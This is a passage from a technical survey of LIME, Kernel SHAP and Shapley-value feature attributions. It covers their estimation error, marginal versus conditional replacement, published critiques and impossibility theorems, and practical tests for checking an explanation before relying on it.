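$$\sum_i(\tilde\varphi_i-\varphi_i)^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\varphi_i^2 ,$$

where $\tilde\varphi_i$ is the estimate and $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive surrogate fits the masked outputs. Strong interactions make $\gamma$ large, and so do Shapley values that are nearly equal. For the sickness score, where both are 1, $\gamma$ is infinite and the bound is empty. Musco and Witter also note that their proof does not cover the released code word for word, because the code fixes the number of masks of each size instead of drawing it at random. They report that Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP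 too.

Musco and Witter explained tree ensembles, for which a separate algorithm computes the exact Shapley values. The table gives the median squared error relative to the sum of squared Shapley values for three of their eight data sets, with ten masks per feature. "SHAP library" is Lundberg and Lee's software, which pairs masks and uses every mask of a given size if the budget allows.

| | Kernel SHAP, basic | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
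|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.041 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 0.088 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

On average, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the library. Using the library's version instead of the basic algorithm made a larger difference, mostly because of pairing, which by itself cut Leverage SHAP's error to about a quarter or less. These errors are squared, so an error of 0.0092 on Communities means that the typical error vector is still about a tenth (0.096) as long as the vector of Shapley values.

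Fumagalli and colleagues add interaction terms to the fit and then divide each term's coefficient equally among its features. For the sickness score, this gives fever $5-8/2=1$. Since pairing already accounts for interactions between two features, only terms for three or more features improve on paired Kernel SHAP. They tested this on 15 explanation tasks, including some for image and language models, with 8 to 101 features and up to 20,000 masks. Three-feature terms gave the best results on five tabular data sets with 8 to 30 features. The gains were modest with 60 features or more, because the fit needs more masks than coefficients and 101 features have 166,650 possible triples.

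Of the other methods compared, only RegressionMSR came close. It approximates the masked outputs with boosted trees and then corrects the result. It did badly on one synthetic task, and the tabular comparisons favoured it because the models there were also tree-based.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) addresses repeated masks. Drawing a mask twice wastes a run, and an algorithm that never repeats one gets the exact answer once it has used them all. Standard errors should shrink as the algorithm approaches that point, so the paper proposes new bootstrap methods that estimate these errors by resampling the masks already drawn.

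Even these methods may be too slow for explaining thousands of inputs. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network, SimSHAP, to predict the Shapley values of an input in a single pass. Its training targets always have the correct sum, but the network only approximates them, so its attributions may have a different sum. A related method, FastSHAP, restores local accuracy by spreading any discrepancy equally over the features, but this can give a null feature part of the correction.

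### Feature selection in the software

Theorem 2 requires a fit without a penalty, but Covert and Lee note that the SHAP library also allows penalties such as the Lasso's. Regularization may be on by default, so a user who wants Shapley values can set the library's `l1_reg` argument to 0 to disable feature selection. Many attributions of exactly zero are a sign that the selection is active.

Under both constraints, feature selection can distort the remaining attributions even when they sum to the correct total. Suppose the explainer keeps only fever, and refits it, in the additive score where fever adds 3 points and cough adds 2. Fever must then account for the whole difference, so it gets 5 instead of 3. LIME's one-feature fit gave fever the correct 3, and the user could tell from the local prediction gap of −1 that something was missing. With the constraints, the gap is zero and the user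 can no longer tell. Selection also still causes the inconsistency found in LIME, since a feature can drop off the list when another feature's contribution grows.

Selection can still be useful when very few features matter. If a model uses only three of its 100 features, leaving out the other 97 removes noise without losing anything, as long as selection finds the right three. The explainer cannot determine this in advance, but a user can check it by repeating the run without selection and with more masks.

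### The published comparison with LIME

Lundberg and Lee used Kernel SHAP with feature selection in the experiment that accompanies Theorem 2. As in their 2016 comparison, one decision tree used all 10 of its features and the other used only 3 of 100. For one input to each tree, they plotted one feature's attribution against the number of model runs. They compared Kernel SHAP with a "debiased lasso" (which selects features with the Lasso and refits them without the penalty), an older method that samples marginal contributions directly, and the open-source version of LIME. They repeated each estimate 200 times and showed the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

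Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than direct sampling to reach a given accuracy, particularly with the Lasso step. The comparison is fair because both methods estimate the same Shapley value, so a narrower range around that value means a better estimate. Lasso selection works best on models like the tree with 3 relevant features out of 100, so the advantage may not be as large for models that use most of their features.

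With more runs, LIME's attributions converge to the coefficients that its own kernel, sampler and penalty produce. The difference between these coefficients and the Shapley values is therefore not an estimation error. Lundberg and Lee conclude that LIME's values can differ significantly from the Shapley values, and the plots support this for the two features shown.

Like the 2016 results, the plots do not show which property LIME violates, because they cover one feature per tree and the two trees are unrelated. They do not identify the kernel as the cause either, because the open-source LIME also has its own rules for replacing absent features and selecting which features to report. To isolate the kernel, an experimenter would have to compute one set of masked outputs and fit the explanation model to it twice without a regularization penalty, changing only the weights.

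## When Shapley attributions are counterintuitive too

Lundberg and Lee also compared LIME with human judgement. They asked 30 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assign credit for the sickness score of 2 to fever and cough. They asked 52 workers to assign credit for a prize to the three men who won it together. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, and the best score set the prize, so they won $5.

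Lundberg and Lee report that the most common answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT (a method for neural networks). They present this as support for Theorem 1. But the result depends on LIME's kernel and on how they phrased the question, and the Shapley values are misleading for other questions.

### Dividing credit for a total

The first man adds $5 to the prize if he joins before the second man and $1 if he joins after. His Shapley value is the average, $3. The second man adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after, so his Shapley value is $2. The third man never adds anything, so his is $0. The next table compares these values with other attributions, calculated without a penalty or sampling noise.

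| | Fever, cough | First, second, third man |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1, 1 | 3, 2, 0 |
| LIME, all masks equally weighted | 1, 1 | 3, 2, 0 |
| LIME, default sampler and kernel for tables | 2.26, 2.26 | 3.76, 2.76, 0 |
| Effect of removing one feature | −3, −3 | 1, 0, 0 |

With equal weights, LIME gives the same attributions as the Shapley values in both cases, because both methods split an interaction between two features equally and neither example has an interaction among three. Only the intercepts differ. The equal-weight surrogate is too high both when no features are present and when all are, by 2 for the sickness score, as before, and by 1 for the prize. Any disagreement between LIME and the participants must therefore come from LIME's kernel, sampler or penalty, not from fitting a linear surrogate.

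The question also favoured methods that satisfy local accuracy, because a person who assigns credit for a score of 2 will normally give answers that add up to 2. The two symptoms play the same role, so anyone who divides the total and treats them alike must answer (1, 1). Equal division and the proportional rule also give (1, 1), although the proportional rule violates consistency.

The prize is a better test because the men's scores differ. Equal division would give each man $1.67, and winner-takes-all would give the first man everything. But dividing it in proportion to the scores gives $2.78, $2.22 and $0, which round to the Shapley values in whole dollars. So the study provides some evidence that people who divide a total choose amounts close to the Shapley values, but hardly any that they care about consistency. Testing that would require asking them about two versions of the same model.

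Agreement with people's answers doesn't show that Shapley attributions help anyone use a model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites two relevant studies. In a survey by Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still relied on it when judging whether a model was ready for deployment. An experiment by Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct.

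### Credit and the effect of removal

If the participants had been doctors deciding which symptom to treat, (1, 1) would have been a bad answer. Curing the fever raises this patient's score from 2 to 5, so the fever's effect is −3. The two symptoms' effects, measured this way, add up to −6, but they don't need to add up to the patient's score because the doctors aren't dividing it between the symptoms.

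Credit is useful for sharing out an amount, such as the three men's $5, and for explaining how the output got from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$. The removal effect is useful for finding out what would happen to this input if one thing changed. The second man's removal effect is zero because the group would have won just as much without him, but that is a poor reason to pay him nothing.

Covert and colleagues trace feature removal to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge a cause by imagining the situation without it. Removing one feature from the actual input is the simplest case. The Shapley value also counts removals from situations that did not occur, such as one in which the patient never had the cough.

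Kumar and colleagues doubt that such an average matches how people explain things. They draw on a review by Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with a particular event that did not happen. Shapley values usually contrast a prediction with the model's average output, which may not be the output for any real input. People also prefer some contrasts to others. In an example Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, either of two mutations gives a beetle longer wings, but only at certain temperatures. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer the temperature as the explanation, because the longer wings would still have grown if one mutation had been missing, but not if the temperature had been wrong.

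Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with dividing the outcome among the three causes, but the Shapley values and the removal effects are closer than that suggests. If long wings count as 1, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, and the removal effects are 1, 0 and 0. Both rank the temperature first, but the Shapley values also give each mutation some credit because it would have mattered without the other.

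### What an absent feature is replaced with

Even after a user has decided to divide credit, the attributions depend on the model's outputs when features are masked. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, another column in the data set that is an exact copy of $x_1$. Both columns average 0, and both equal 1 for the input being explained.

Marginal replacement, also called interventional replacement, fills in an absent feature with a value drawn from the whole data set, whatever the other features are. The alternative is to draw the value only from rows that match the features still present, which gives the conditional expectation of the output.

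| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$** | **1, 0** | **1/2, 1/2** |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Marginal replacement then averages over all values of $x_1$, while the conditional expectation uses the fact that $x_1$ must also be 1. So $x_2$ is a null feature in the first column but not in the second, where it gets half the credit. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of masked output agree only when the features are independent.

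Marginal and conditional Shapley attributions are both locally accurate and consistent, each relative to its own masked outputs. A user who computes attributions from one set of outputs and judges them by the other can find violations of consistency. For example, if the model changes from $x_1$ to $0.1x_2$, all of $x_2$'s marginal contributions under marginal replacement rise from 0 to 0.1, but its conditional Shapley value falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

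Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations. To compute these values, they assume features are independent, which turns the conditional expectation into marginal replacement. Kernel SHAP therefore returns (1, 0) in this example, while their definition gives (1/2, 1/2).

#### Which replacement to use

Covert and colleagues argue for removing features with conditional expectations, which they consider the only method consistent with the axioms of probability. This method can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, and Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether it should. Merrick and Taly find such credit paradoxical. Adler and colleagues want it because it can expose a proxy, as when a lender's model uses neighbourhood in place of race.

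Michiels and colleagues think the right choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on who needs the explanation. They describe a model that uses only the first of two statistically related inputs. In a court, the inputs are previous offences and race, and the convict needs to know whether the model uses race. Marginal replacement correctly gives race zero credit. In a hospital, the inputs are a high heart rate and obesity, and the model predicts the risk of a heart attack. They prefer conditional replacement in this case, which gives obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

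A conditional expectation is not enough in the hospital case, though. If a third condition causes both obesity and a high heart rate, the two are associated and obesity still gets credit, but losing weight may do nothing. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but they use associations because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

Michiels and colleagues split each conditional Shapley value into a direct part and a part that comes from dependence between features. For the copied column, the direct parts are 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the dependent parts are 0 and 1/2. From this split, the convict can see that the model does not use race. But the direct parts add up to only 1/2, while the marginal Shapley values are 1 and 0, so the direct part is not a substitute for marginal replacement. They also point out that neither part is locally accurate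 by itself.

#### Problems with both replacements

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They object to conditional expectations because adding a redundant column changes the explanation. Suppose a model outputs $x_Ax_B$, where the two features are independent, average 0 and both equal 1 for this input. Each feature gets 1/2. If the list of features also includes $C$, an exact copy of $B$, the paper's formulas give 2/3 to $A$ and 1/6 each to $B$ and $C$. The model's output hasn't changed, but $A$ now appears four times as important as $B$. If $B$ is a protected characteristic and $C$ a harmless-looking proxy, an auditor's verdict could depend on whether $C$ was in the list.

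Adding the copy changes $A$'s credit only when the model has an interaction. For the model $x_A+x_B$, the copy leaves $A$'s credit at 1 and splits $B$'s credit of 1 equally between $B$ and $C$. An auditor can avoid the problem in either case by treating exact copies as one feature. For columns that are correlated but not identical, there is no obvious threshold for merging them.

Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, a remedy that Kumar and colleagues discuss. If $x_2$ is known to derive from $x_1$, only the order with $x_1$ first counts, and the conditional attributions become (1, 0). This is one of the weighted averages over orders described earlier, so it remains locally accurate and consistent but does not satisfy symmetry. It also requires the user to know which feature is the cause.

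Marginal replacement can create inputs that cannot exist. Kumar and colleagues imagine a data set whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third value produces rows such as (1, 2, −3), which are unlike anything the model was trained on. The model's outputs for these rows then affect the explanation of a real one. According to Kumar and colleagues, Slack and colleagues showed that developers can exploit this to build models for which methods like LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

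Shapley attributions can be counterintuitive even when nobody intends to mislead. In the example with the copied column, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so the models $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ make the same prediction for every real row. Their marginal Shapley values are (1, 0) and (11, −10), respectively. Shapley values computed with conditional expectations are (1/2, 1/2) for both models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Equally good models can rank collinear features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore changes between models, while one that stays the same must misrepresent one of the models or leave the two features tied. The conditional Shapley values of the copied column are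 an example of a tie.

### Is additivity to blame?

Kumar and colleagues raise other objections that apply even when features are independent and both replacements agree. They trace these objections to additivity across models, which game theorists often use as an axiom to derive the Shapley value. They quote a textbook's description of additivity as mathematically convenient and less innocent than the other axioms.

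Without additivity, the remaining Shapley axioms also allow a rule that gives null features zero and divides the total equally among the rest. For a score to which fever adds 3 points and cough adds 2, this rule gives each symptom 2.5. But the rule is not consistent, because a feature's attribution can fall when its own contributions haven't changed. If cough's contribution rises to 4, fever gets 3.5, and if cough's contribution then returns to 2, fever's attribution drops back to 2.5, although fever added 3 points throughout. By Young's theorem, consistency, symmetry and local accuracy together imply additivity, so rejecting additivity means rejecting at least one of the three.

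Kumar and colleagues' example of a product is harder to dismiss. If a model multiplies independent features that all average 0, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0.1$, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2. This is a reasonable division of credit, since replacing either factor with its average reduces the output to 0, but it is useless as a guide to changing the output. Adding 0.1 to $x_1$ raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.1 to $x_2$ raises it by 1.

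### The impossibility theorems

Kumar and colleagues also give the example of a one-feature model that outputs $2-(x-1)^2$. If $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 0. For a person with $x=1$, the model outputs 2, so the attribution to $x$ is +2. That person might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output further, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it.

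Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalise this failure. They consider methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. This is local accuracy with the baseline average as $v(\varnothing)$.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

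Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients.

A lender's model with one feature is enough to show the argument. On a standardised scale, an applicant's income is 0, and the baseline consists of two equally common groups with incomes of −1 and 1. By completeness, the attribution must be the applicant's score minus the average score of those groups. Consider three models that all give this applicant a score of 0:

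| Score as income rises slightly from 0 | Score at −1 and at 1 | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | −3 | 3 |
| Rises | 3 | −3 |
| Falls | −3 | 3 |

The score could therefore either rise or fall when the attribution is 3. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. The result extends to many features by linearity, because a model may depend on only one of them. It requires a class of models that includes piecewise linear functions like those in the table, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

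A user who looks only at the attribution to decide whether the model has some property, such as a score that rises with income, is running a hypothesis test. The test's sensitivity is the lowest rate at which it is right about models with the property, and its specificity is the lowest rate at which it is right about models without it. The sum of the two can never exceed 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

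This rules out a guarantee for all models but does not show that attributions are usually wrong, so Bilodeau and colleagues add a result about averages. They take the models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the output at $x=1$. They state that the attribution's sign differs from the slope's for between 25% and 50% of the models. For $n=2$ and a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the figure is 31%. The printed proposition does not require a mean of 0, but it needs some such condition, because the signs differ for only about 1% of the models if the whole baseline is at $x=0.87$, which the proposition allows.

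The experiments are stronger evidence about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and explained 20 inputs per network. They then tried to infer from the attributions whether increasing a feature's value would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and two gradient methods could do better on simple tabular data, but all methods were close to guessing on images, where each pixel was a feature. Replacing LIME with Shapley values can therefore make an explanation less useful for questions about small changes to a feature.

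#### The same problem with on/off features

The theorem concerns features that can change gradually, so it does not directly cover words that are either present or deleted. But the sickness score has the same problem. Keep the scores for neither symptom, cough alone and both symptoms at 0, 5 and 2, so that removing the fever always raises this patient's score by 3. Now vary the score for fever alone:

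| Score for fever alone | Effect of having fever, given the cough | Shapley value of fever |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | −3 | 50 |
| 5 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 |
| −7 | −3 | −5 |

The score for fever alone is for a patient without a cough, yet changing it can give fever any Shapley value. LIME's attributions have the same weakness under any kernel that gives such patients noticeable weight. The value of 0 comes from two contributions that cancel, as happened at the kernel width where fever's attribution was 0.

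Readers of real explanations can overlook this possibility. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. That inference would be safe if the criteria did not interact.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question, then running the model on the relevant inputs. Measuring the effect of removing one word from a document takes two runs, one with the word and one without.

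The theorem is about what a user can infer from attribution methods that have both completeness and linearity, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey misstate it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties together.

### Credit for features that this prediction does not use

Suppose a lender approves an existing customer who has a good repayment record and a new customer who has a steady job. An existing customer with a good record but no steady job applies and gets approved. Each of the three features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. If approval counts as 1, the average output is 1/2, and the Shapley values are:

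| Good record | Existing customer | No steady job |
|---|---|---|
| 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 |

The applicant's lack of a job gets a negative attribution, even though the applicant is an existing customer and the model uses job status only for new customers. This happens because half of the feature orders add job status before customer status. At that point, the calculation still allows for the applicant being a new customer.

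Shapley values can be nonzero for features that the model doesn't use at the point being explained. Amoukou and Brunel derive this for all models that apply different linear formulas in different regions, which include many neural networks. In their example, the model uses one pair of features when $x_6\le0$ and another pair when $x_6>0$. When $x_6\le0$, a feature in the second pair with coefficient $a$ still gets a Shapley value proportional to $a$ times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. The size of this Shapley value also grows with the probability that $x_6$ is positive. The features are independent and the calculations are exact, so neither correlation nor sampling error can be the cause. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME also has trouble identifying the locally important features of this model.

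Amoukou and Brunel conclude that both methods can credit features that do not influence the output, but this is too strong for Shapley values. The job is not a null feature, since it decides the outcome for new customers. By their formula, a feature gets zero if its coefficient is zero in every region and it plays no part in separating the regions. They have shown that a Shapley value can depend on regions other than the one containing the input.

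A series of papers reaches a similar conclusion using logic. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some irreducible rule that explains the prediction. In the loan example, being an existing customer with a good record guarantees approval, and neither condition does so alone. This is the only irreducible rule, so the job is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can get non-zero Shapley values while relevant ones get zero. *A Refutation* proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

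*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because Shapley values count sets of features that an explanation should disregard. In the loan example, these would be the sets that don't fix the customer's status. But a rule that chooses its sets separately for each model no longer has fixed weights, and it can lose consistency for the same reason the Saabas method for trees does.

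A simpler solution is to change the masked outputs. If the applicant only wants a comparison with other existing customers, the explainer can keep that status fixed in every mask. The good record then gets 1/2 and the job gets 0. The attributions still add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average, which is now the average for existing customers.

Amoukou and Brunel propose a method called R-LOCO instead. It groups inputs for which the same features matter, measures how much worse the predictions for a group become when a model lacks a feature, and assigns that result to every input in the group. This keeps distant regions from affecting the explanation, but R-LOCO does not divide up the output for a single input, so local accuracy does not apply to it.

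### When an explanation is informative

A reader may still learn little about a model from a correct attribution. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative. Before seeing the explanation, the reader knows that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees, and knows its output for one input. The explanation narrows the set of possible models to those that would have received the same explanation. It is informative if this smaller set is also less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels (the Rademacher complexity).

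By this standard, Shapley values computed with marginal replacement are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The values for an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for points that share at least one coordinate with that input. When features are continuous, a random sample will almost never contain such a point. A deep tree can therefore match a given explanation through its outputs at these points, whatever its outputs are elsewhere. For trees of limited depth, Shapley values are informative if the sample is large enough, because a shallow tree has too few leaves to set its outputs at these points separately from its outputs elsewhere.

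The same negative result holds for sums of single-feature functions, if each function can be a deep tree. This is surprising because each feature's Shapley value in such a model is exactly what its function contributes at this input, relative to that function's average. But an applicant who learns that income added 0.2 to the score still does not know what a slightly higher income would have added. The explanation is true, and "uninformative" here means only that it does not carry over to other inputs.

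Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are meaningless for auditing unless the developer supplies more information. The developer could disclose that the model is simple, for example by stating a tree's maximum depth, or certify that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. They prove that such a certificate makes gradient explanations informative for differentiable functions with bounded gradients. Their definition of an informative explanation assumes a reader who has only the output and the explanation, so an auditor who can run the model does not depend on the disclosure or the certificate.

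### No surrogate is best everywhere

Lundberg and Lee unify attribution methods by the form of the explanation, then use properties of the attributions to choose among them. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) instead unify eight methods by showing that each fits a linear function to the model. The methods differ only in the loss and in the neighbourhood, which is the distribution of altered inputs used for the fit. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) use squared error on masks. C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, uses squared error on inputs with added noise. The other four, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, match the linear function's slopes to the model's.

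From this viewpoint, the Shapley kernel is one neighbourhood among many. Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a surrogate fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as great as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the class can achieve across all inputs.

For the sickness score, the distance is 2 points. The fit with absolute error showed that the sizes of an additive surrogate's four errors add up to at least 8, so they average at least 2.

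| Fever, cough | Intercept | Error: neither | Error: one symptom | Error: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (Shapley) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −3, −3 (removal effects) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 (even weights) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The surrogate that uses removal effects is the right one for a doctor who will treat one symptom, since it is exact for this patient before and after treatment. The Shapley surrogate divides the total among the symptoms, so it is exact when all symptoms are present and when none are, but it predicts 1 instead of 5 after the doctor treats one symptom.

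The theorem lets an adversary choose the second neighbourhood, which may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, so it doesn't show that a given explanation is bad for a given purpose. It does mean that asking for the best explanation makes no sense until the user has named a neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which six attribution methods explained the same predictions on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. If the methods fit different neighbourhoods, we should expect some of that disagreement even when every method works as intended.

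Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that recovers the model exactly whenever the model belongs to the class of surrogates. On masks, both LIME without a penalty and Kernel SHAP do this, as the additive score showed earlier. But they object to explaining a model of continuous inputs with a surrogate that takes only ones and zeros as input, which they do not regard as true function approximation.

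The objection matters even for a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is its coefficient. (They give the explanation's intercept as the model's constant $b$, but local accuracy requires the average output, $b+\sum w_i\mathbb{E}[x_i]$.) An applicant with an average income gets an attribution of zero for income, however large the coefficient. That is correct because income didn't set this applicant apart from the average, but an applicant who wants to know whether earning more would help needs to know $w_i$.

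## Testing an explanation before relying on it

No test of an explanation can reveal that it correctly answers the wrong question, as when an applicant needs $w_i$ and gets a Shapley value. Bad settings, however, have measurable effects. The tests below start with the one that needs the least computation, and most of them reuse one set of masked outputs.

The example is a model that scores the four-word note "fever cough fatigue rash". Fever and cough have the same effects as in the sickness score, fatigue always adds 2 points, and the model ignores "rash":

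$$v=5z_{\text{fever}}+5z_{\text{cough}}-8z_{\text{fever}}z_{\text{cough}}+2z_{\text{fatigue}}.$$

The note scores 4 and an empty note scores 0. Apart from sampling noise, text LIME at its default settings gives a weight of 2.62 to fatigue, 0.62 to rash, and −0.13 each to fever and cough. A reader would conclude that the rash matters more than the fever.

### Record the settings

Before running any test, write down:

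- the interpretable features and what replaces an absent one
- how LIME draws masks, how many, and the random seed
- the kernel and its width
- the output being explained and its scale
- the penalty and the limit on the number of features

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, which they offer as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. It covers most of these settings and how the study displays the weights, since a chart of absolute values hides the sign. No item names the kernel width or the regression penalty, although either can erase a LIME attribution, so a LIME user should add both to the checklist.

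The checklist also includes evidence that the explanation depends on the model. One way to test this is to replace the model's learned parameters with random ones and generate the explanation again. If the attributions hardly change, they reflect the input or the stand-in values more than anything the model has learned.

### Compare the surrogate with the model at both ends

The next test compares the surrogate with the model on the full input and on one with everything absent, which takes two model runs. In the example, LIME's surrogate gives 5.84 for the full note, so the local prediction gap is 1.84. For an empty note, the surrogate gives its intercept, 2.85, while the model gives 0. A gap is too large if it is similar in size to the attributions the reader wants to use, and the gap of 1.84 is larger than three of the four attributions.

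The signs of the two errors suggest their cause. A penalty or a limit on the number of features usually makes the surrogate too high at one end and too low at the other. An interaction between two features makes it too high at both ends or too low at both, as here. Refitting with all features and no penalty can check this diagnosis. If the errors remain, the weighting of the masks may be responsible. For tabular data, it also helps to compare the surrogate with the average output over rows in the same ranges, because the gap may come from dividing the feature values into ranges.

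The Interpretable Machine Learning lecture slides *LIME Pitfalls* include an example from credit data. A random forest gives an applicant a probability of 0.143, while a linear surrogate with three features gives 0.283, about twice as high. An additive model with all nine features gives 0.148. That model also allows curved effects, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the six extra features.

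LEAF, a Python framework for evaluating local linear explanations, includes a similar test. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, define local concordance as 1 minus the absolute gap between the model's output and the explanation's, or zero if the gap exceeds 1. They compute it using only the features shown to the user. For a forest that gave a person a 0.72 probability of being a frequent caffeine user, LIME with four features had an average concordance of 0.78. The four largest SHAP values scored 0.949 because, without the other six, they brought the total to only 0.67.

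Like the gap, local concordance does not test the intercept. Sarpong and Commey describe LIME's attributions as complete only under the Shapley kernel, but the attributions have the correct total in any fit that is forced to match the model at both the instance and the baseline. Matching at both points therefore doesn't prove that the attributions are Shapley values.

### Solve the fit with every mask

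With 12 features or fewer, a user can run the model on every mask, since 12 features have 4,096 masks, fewer than the 5,000 that LIME draws by default for text. To reproduce LIME without sampling noise, the user can weight each mask by its probability of being drawn times its kernel weight, then fit a weighted regression to the outputs. For tables, the user must average each output over several stand-in rows, so some noise remains unless the stand-in values are fixed.

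If the exact attributions differ noticeably from those of the original run, that run needed more masks; otherwise, the settings caused whatever looks wrong. The exact fit for the four-word note needs only 16 masks and still gives "rash" an attribution of 0.62, so drawing more masks would not help.

The same outputs give exact Shapley values. Anyone who uses the SHAP library to compute them should check its sampling budget. The default is $2M+2{,}048$ masks for $M$ features, according to Amparore and colleagues. That covers every mask for up to 11 features. With 12, the library samples masks unless the user raises the budget to 4,096.

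### Test consistency with interactions

One test for inconsistency is to add a feature that the model ignores and check that its attribution is zero. For text, this can be a nonsense word that a wrapper removes before the text reaches the model. The test uses only the added word's weight, because the kernel depends on the number of features and so adding a word also changes the other attributions. In the example, the model already ignores "rash", so its weight of 0.62 clearly fails the test.

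A weight of zero is weaker evidence, because a feature the model ignores gets zero under any weighting if the model has no interactions. The user can create an interaction by adding a number to the stored outputs wherever two other features are both present. This requires no new model runs and doesn't change the contributions of the feature under test.

Suppose we are testing fatigue, and we add 8 points to the model's output for every note that has both fever and cough. Fatigue contributes 2 points before and after the change, but its attribution falls from 2.62 to 2.00. If we also raise fatigue's own effect by 0.1, its attribution still falls, from 2.62 to 2.10, so a larger effect gets a smaller attribution, as in the earlier pair of models.

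Adding a purely linear term cannot reveal this fault. If the user adds 3 points for every note with a cough, the surrogate can match the change exactly by raising cough's coefficient by 3. The errors stay the same on every mask, so the old solution with that one adjustment is still the best fit, whatever the weights, and fatigue stays at 2.62 and rash at 0.62. The surrogate cannot match an interaction exactly, so the fit spreads the error over the coefficients, and the weights determine which ones change. A linear term is useful only for finding the inconsistency caused by limiting the number of features.

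Testing with an added interaction between two features can also miss a fault. Suppose a fit with four features imposes both anchors and weights the other 14 masks equally. It passes for every pair, but adding an interaction among three features changes the fourth feature's attribution by 1/16 of the interaction's size. Interactions among three features are therefore worth testing too.

A user who has every masked output can run a quicker check. Without a penalty, a consistent weighting gives each feature an average of its marginal contributions, so the attribution must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. Fatigue's contributions are all 2 and rash's are all 0, so their attributions of 2.62 and 0.62 cannot come from a consistent weighting. Fever's contributions are −3 and 5, so its attribution of −0.13 passes. A failure in the exact fit probably comes from the combination of sampler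 and kernel, while a failure only in the sampled fit probably comes from the number of masks.

### Change the width and the seed

An analyst can also refit the stored outputs at several kernel widths without running the model again. The table gives results for the four-word note, with no penalty or sampling noise. The widths are in the units LIME's software uses.

| Fit | Fever, cough (each) | Fatigue | Rash | Intercept (model: 0) | Value at the input (model: 4) |
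|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text LIME, width 10 | −1.66 | 3.17 | 1.17 | 4.23 | 5.25 |
| Text LIME, width 25 (default) | −0.13 | 2.62 | 0.62 | 2.85 | 5.84 |
| Text LIME, width 50 | 0.98 | 2.52 | 0.52 | 1.60 | 6.60 |
| All masks equally | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley kernel | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Removing one word at a time | −3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

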